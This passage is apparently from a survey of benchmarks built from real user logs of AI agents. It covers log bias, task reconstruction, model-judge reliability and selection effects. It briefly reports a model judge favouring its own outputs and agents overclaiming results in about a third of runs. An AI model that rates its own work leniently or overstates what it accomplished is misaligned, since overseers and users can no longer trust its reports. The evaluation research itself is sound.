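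Keyword matching can be useful for short questions. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, used real search logs from the Danish National Encyclopedia, where people typically type a bare topic such as "Menneskets anatomi" (human anatomy). Adding keyword matching there raised the share of real queries that returned at least one article from 62.6% to 72.2%. However, an encyclopedia has an article named after almost every topic, whereas a student who writes "Timetable?" may be using a word that appears on dozens of pages.

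Hussain and Nielbo estimated how often a language model has to rewrite a query before the search finds anything. They report estimates of more than 90% from synthetic queries and 27.8% from real ones, but the two figures don't seem to measure the same thing. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which the simpler search found nothing. Their coverage figures imply that the same search found nothing for about 40% of one synthetic set, which consisted of keyword phrases. Measured this way, the difference between that set and the real queries is about 12 percentage points, rather than more than 60.

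Shortening generated queries doesn't make them realistic. A language model condensed longer questions into these keyword phrases, but phrases such as "impressionism French painting 19th-century style" are still richer in vocabulary than what people type. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) examined a public test collection in which real queries were also shorter than generated ones, though the collection has only 82 queries.

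### Requests that never reach the log

Logs leave out people who don't use the system and contain little from those who tried it and left. Someone who uses a coding agent all day may contribute hundreds of sessions, while a person who gave up after one bad answer contributes one. Sampling users instead of sessions would show what a typical user wants rather than what a typical request looks like, but the logs would still lack the requests that people who left would have made if they had stayed.

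People who stop using a system may differ systematically from those who stay. Seshadri and colleagues found that a customer-service agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English. If people are more likely to leave when a system works badly for them, a growing share of the requests in its log will come from people for whom it works well.

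Users who stay also learn not to ask for things the assistant does badly. Suppose someone wants an assistant to do 50 things a month. Forty are of type A, which it does correctly 90% of the time, and 10 are of type C, which it does correctly 10% of the time. If they stop asking for C after its first failure, they will make about 1.1 type C requests on average. Type C then makes up under 3% of their logged requests, although it accounts for 20% of what they want. The assistant succeeds on 88% of the logged requests but would succeed on 74% of everything the person wanted.

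Persistent users distort the proportions in the opposite direction. A person who rewords a failed request five times adds five entries to the log for one goal. Keeping only the first request of each session, as Kim and colleagues did, removes most of these repeats but also removes requests that people make only after seeing a first result.

People also adapt their wording to the system they are using. Visitors to the Danish encyclopedia may type bare topics because they have used search boxes for years. If the encyclopedia replaced its search box with a chatbot, the old log might be a poor guide to the new questions. In DeepMind's Playhouse, people similarly gave somewhat easier instructions to weaker agents. A developer who trains an agent only on its own log could therefore keep improving it at requests that users already know it can handle.

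It may help to look separately at the first sessions of new users, who haven't yet learned the system's limits, and at what people start asking for after it gains a new ability. Surveys from before a launch are useful for the same reason. The Warsaw students wrote their questions before they had a chatbot to adapt to, and Kucia and Gawlik couldn't match 49% of them to any single page. Some were ambiguous, and others needed live data or details about the student. If the chatbot kept failing on such questions, students would probably stop asking them, and a later log would greatly understate how often students had them.

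## Turning logged requests into tasks that can be scored

A logged request lacks most of what a scripted task has. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to "fix the date bug from yesterday." The log holds the message and some of the files the agent opened, but probably not the whole project or a test for the bug. Someone has to rebuild the project before another agent can attempt the request, and decide what counts as a fix before the attempt can be scored.

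Three projects handle this in different ways:

| | *RealClawBench* | Shi and colleagues | *K-Bench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | employees' OpenClaw sessions | users' coding sessions | users' sessions with a scientific agent |
| Tasks | 281 | 129 | 178 |
| Instruction | rewritten to stand alone | distilled from the session | first message, unchanged |
| Surroundings | rebuilt | rebuilt, with gaps filled by a model | attached files only |
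| Scoring | a program for each task | a model judge with a human rubric | three model judges |

### A program for each request

*RealClawBench* rebuilt each workspace from the files, commands and other evidence in the session. It rewrote the request to make sense without earlier messages, then used a program written for the task to inspect the final files and output. It replaced private services with stand-ins where possible and dropped the remaining tasks that needed them, along with requests whose results were a matter of taste.

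Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 14 models, completing 65.8% of the tasks on average over three runs. GPT-5.5 completed 65.0%, and 281 tasks are too few to tell which of the two is better. Newer models would probably do better.

The programs can still be stricter than the person who asked. In one task, the agent had to stop an error message from exposing access tokens. Some models fixed the leak but failed because they left out a confirmation message that the task required. Someone worried about leaked tokens would probably have accepted the fix.

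Rewriting may also have made the instructions more explicit than the originals. The researchers counted eight features, such as naming a project folder or specifying a format, and found an average of 6.37 per instruction, compared with 3.85 for SWE-bench. They treat this as evidence of realism, but they counted the features after the rewriting, and instructions need file names and formats if a program is to check the results. Such constraints appear in 91.8% of the instructions, but most prompts in the log that Kim and colleagues studied gave little beyond the problem itself. Counting the same features in the employees' original messages would show how many came from the rewriting.

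### A rebuilt workspace and a human rubric

Of the 300 candidate sessions that Shi and colleagues had selected to match their traffic, 129 became tasks. Their admission rules exclude:

- fragments and follow-up requests whose context they can't recover
- trivial edits, simple lookups and requests that only involve setting something up
- requests that depend on missing private files
- requests that need a login, remote system or internal platform they can't reproduce
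- requests with the same goal as one already kept

Claude Sonnet 4.6 voted five times on each candidate, and people reviewed the close votes. The rule against duplicates makes the tasks more varied, but the task set doesn't show how common a request is, because 20 requests for the same kind of game would leave only one task.

To rebuild a workspace, language models restore the file contents that appear in the session, infer missing parts from the surrounding code and download public data. Software then repeats the original agent's tool calls in the rebuilt workspace. For each call t, a model rates how closely the new result matches the recorded one, giving a score mₜ between 0 and 1. Over n rated calls,

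replay score = (1/n) Σ mₜ

The average replay score was 0.92 over 132 test sessions. In a separate check, people accepted 38 of 46 rebuilt workspaces. But a high score doesn't guarantee a usable task. If nine of ten calls match but the tenth, which starts the program, fails completely, the score is 0.9 and the task may be impossible. Replay also tests only the calls the first agent made, and a different agent might open a file whose contents a model invented. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks still lacked core files after human review.

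For scoring, a model inspects the finished work, runs it where necessary and grades 11 qualities from 0 to 2. It does this three times. Write w_d for the weight of quality d and μ_d for its average grade. When all 11 qualities apply,

score = 100 × Σ w_d × μ_d / 2

Accuracy carries 50% of the weight, code quality 35% and user experience 15%. The rubric can catch faults that software tests miss. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the internal functions of a workflow application but left a placeholder where the interface should have been, and scored zero for interaction.

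Adding up scores for separate qualities gives credit even for work that nobody can use. One model wrote a login service that didn't compile, yet the service scored 47 out of 100 when all qualities counted equally. With the usual weights, it would have scored about 42. A total of 80 therefore doesn't mean the agent fulfilled 80% of the requests.

To calibrate the judge, Shi and colleagues had two annotators grade the same work, then had a third person read their reasons and set the reference grades. They then revised the judge's instructions to bring its grades closer to the reference. On 56 pieces of work, the judge agreed with the reference 93.0% of the time about whether a quality deserved more than zero, almost exactly as often as the two annotators did. High agreement is easier to achieve if most grades are above zero.

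For exact grades, the weighted average of Cohen's kappa was 0.34 between the two annotators but only 0.14 between the judge and the annotators. The judge may be good enough to find unusable work, but small differences between models' scores are not very reliable.

### Scientific requests as they arrived

*K-Bench* avoids both rewriting and reconstruction. In August 2026, it drew 200 random sessions from about 18,000 on K-Dense Web, a platform where scientists give an agent requests and files. It excluded 22 because at least one of the nine models tested refused the request. Of the remaining 178, 59 concern life sciences, 59 clinical work and health, 43 physical sciences, engineering or computing, and 17 chemistry, drugs or materials.

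Each model received the user's first message word for word, with any attachments, and had one attempt. The models had web access and ordinary tools but not the platform's scientific databases or added skills, so a request could be harder in the test than it was for the user's agent.

Three models judged all 1,602 runs without being told which model had produced them. They could open the files each run left behind and gave an overall score from 0 to 10, where 8 means a scientist would accept the work with minor edits. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 8.04 (95% interval 7.80 to 8.23), and Claude Opus 5 averaged 7.62.

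GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the judges, and the only one to rank itself first. The other two put Claude Opus 5 ahead. After adjusting for each judge's strictness, the researchers estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own work by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between first and second place.

The judges ranked the models in largely the same order but disagreed on how often the models succeeded. The strictest judge rated 22.2% of runs fully successful, and the most lenient rated 48.9%. A majority vote put the figure at 40.1%. No person scored the runs, so it is unclear which figure is closest to what the scientists would have said.

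The judges noticed problems that a reader of the final message could miss. Almost half of the runs (47.9%) left no output file, although some requests needed only a written answer. The most common fault was overclaiming, which the judges reported in 31.4% of assessments.

Using only the first message leaves out requirements that people add later. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead group conversations and code changes that serve one goal, sometimes across several sessions. They write a single task statement from the whole group, along with tests and a rubric. This keeps the later requirements, but it gives the agent at the start requirements that the developer may have worked out gradually. The best of 12 combinations of model and harness completed 39.3% of the tasks.

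### How selecting checkable requests distorts the result

A log-derived benchmark can match the log's mix of request types and still misrepresent the requests within each type. Suppose half of all requests are for bug fixes and half for web pages, and the researchers keep only requests they can check. The success rates here are invented:

| Type | Share of log | Share that is checkable | Success if checkable | Success otherwise |
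|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 50% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Web page | 50% | 20% | 70% | 40% |

The researchers select equal numbers of each type, so the total variation distance from the log is zero. The agent's success rate on the benchmark is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 75%. On the full log, the agent succeeds on 68% of bug fixes and 46% of web pages, or 57% overall. The benchmark result is 18 points too high even though its mix of task types matches the log's.

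In general, let pᵢ be the share of type i, cᵢ the part of that type that is checkable, and sᵢ and uᵢ the success rates on checkable and other requests. Then

overestimate = Σ pᵢ (1 − cᵢ)(sᵢ − uᵢ)

The error is zero if the agent does equally well on both kinds of request, but researchers can't check that without a way to score the requests they left out.

On the scientific requests in *K-Bench*, runs succeeded by majority vote 50.7% of the time without attachments and 35.6% with them. Keeping only requests without files, which are easier to reproduce, would have raised the overall success rate from 40.1% to 50.7%. It would also have hidden differences between models, because attachments lowered weak models' scores by 1.3 to 1.5 points but made almost no difference to the strongest.

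*RealClawBench* narrowed 76,155 sessions to 6,995 with clear, usable requests, then to 5,260 by removing failed or unclear sessions that had no verifiable final state. If the best model's 65.8% success rate holds for all 5,260, its rate on the 6,995 could be from 49% to 74%, depending on how many of the removed requests it would complete. The rate is probably below 65.8%, since requests that the original agent failed on were more likely to be removed.

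The final tasks closely matched the 76,155 sessions in task type, number of user turns and use of tools. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for no overlap, was below 0.05 on each measure. This similarity doesn't show that the tasks are as difficult as the requests they replaced.

*REAP* (2026) selects even more directly for success. It builds tasks from conversations with a coding assistant, using code that developers accepted and kept, and relies on the project's existing tests. Requests that the assistant couldn't handle produce no such code, so they can't become tasks.

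Selection can also make a benchmark too hard, and excluding trivial edits probably does. But Shi and colleagues also exclude requests that need private files or remote systems, and those requests may be difficult, so it isn't clear whether the remaining tasks are too hard or too easy overall. Researchers could estimate the net effect by drawing a small random sample of requests before any filtering and asking the original users to judge new attempts, with access to their own files and accounts. This would be slow, but a few hundred requests might be enough to show whether the filtered tasks are much easier or harder.

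### Rankings on log-derived and conventional tasks

There is little evidence on whether log-derived tasks would change which agent a developer chooses. *RealClawBench* compares its requests with those in conventional benchmarks, but does not compare agents' scores on the two. The closest evidence is the drop Kim and colleagues measured on benchmark tasks that were reworded but kept the same goals.

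Comparing scores from separate papers is risky because the harness can change how models rank. GPT-5.5 scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the OpenClaw tasks. On Shi and colleagues' tasks, it was narrowly ahead in one harness (78.1 to 76.9) but behind in another (82.9 to 85.7). A fair test would run the same models in the same harness on both kinds of task.

### Privacy and new samples

Privacy rules affect whose requests a benchmark can include and who else can use it. The sessions in *RealClawBench* all came from employees of the organization that ran the agent. The researchers had authorization to use the sessions, removed private details and released the resulting tasks. Shi and colleagues had their users' consent and released selected prompts rather than the full traffic.

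*K-Bench* relied on the platform's terms of service for permission to use the requests. Its researchers didn't notify users individually or remove identifying details before sending the requests and attachments to outside model providers. They used services set up not to retain the data, and they are keeping the tasks private. Unchanged requests are more realistic, but outsiders can't test new models on these, and the privacy risk is considerable because a third of them concern clinical work and health.

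Any sample also goes out of date as people find new uses for agents. *RealClawBench* repeated its procedure on 11,638 later sessions and obtained 34 new tasks. GPT-5.5 now came first with 71.6%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 61.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose from twelfth to fifth. The rank correlation between the old and new scores is about 0.67. Chance is a likely explanation for much of the reshuffling, since the mix of requests had barely changed and the 10-point gap at the top amounts to only about three tasks.

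*REAP* regularly renews its tasks, keeping those whose code changes can still be cleanly undone in the current version of the project. This keeps the tasks up to date but favours code that other developers have not changed since.

When a new sample replaces an old one, a change in scores can come from the agents or from the requests. Running the old and new agents on both sets of tasks would separate the two effects, so developers should keep the old tasks even after they stop being representative.
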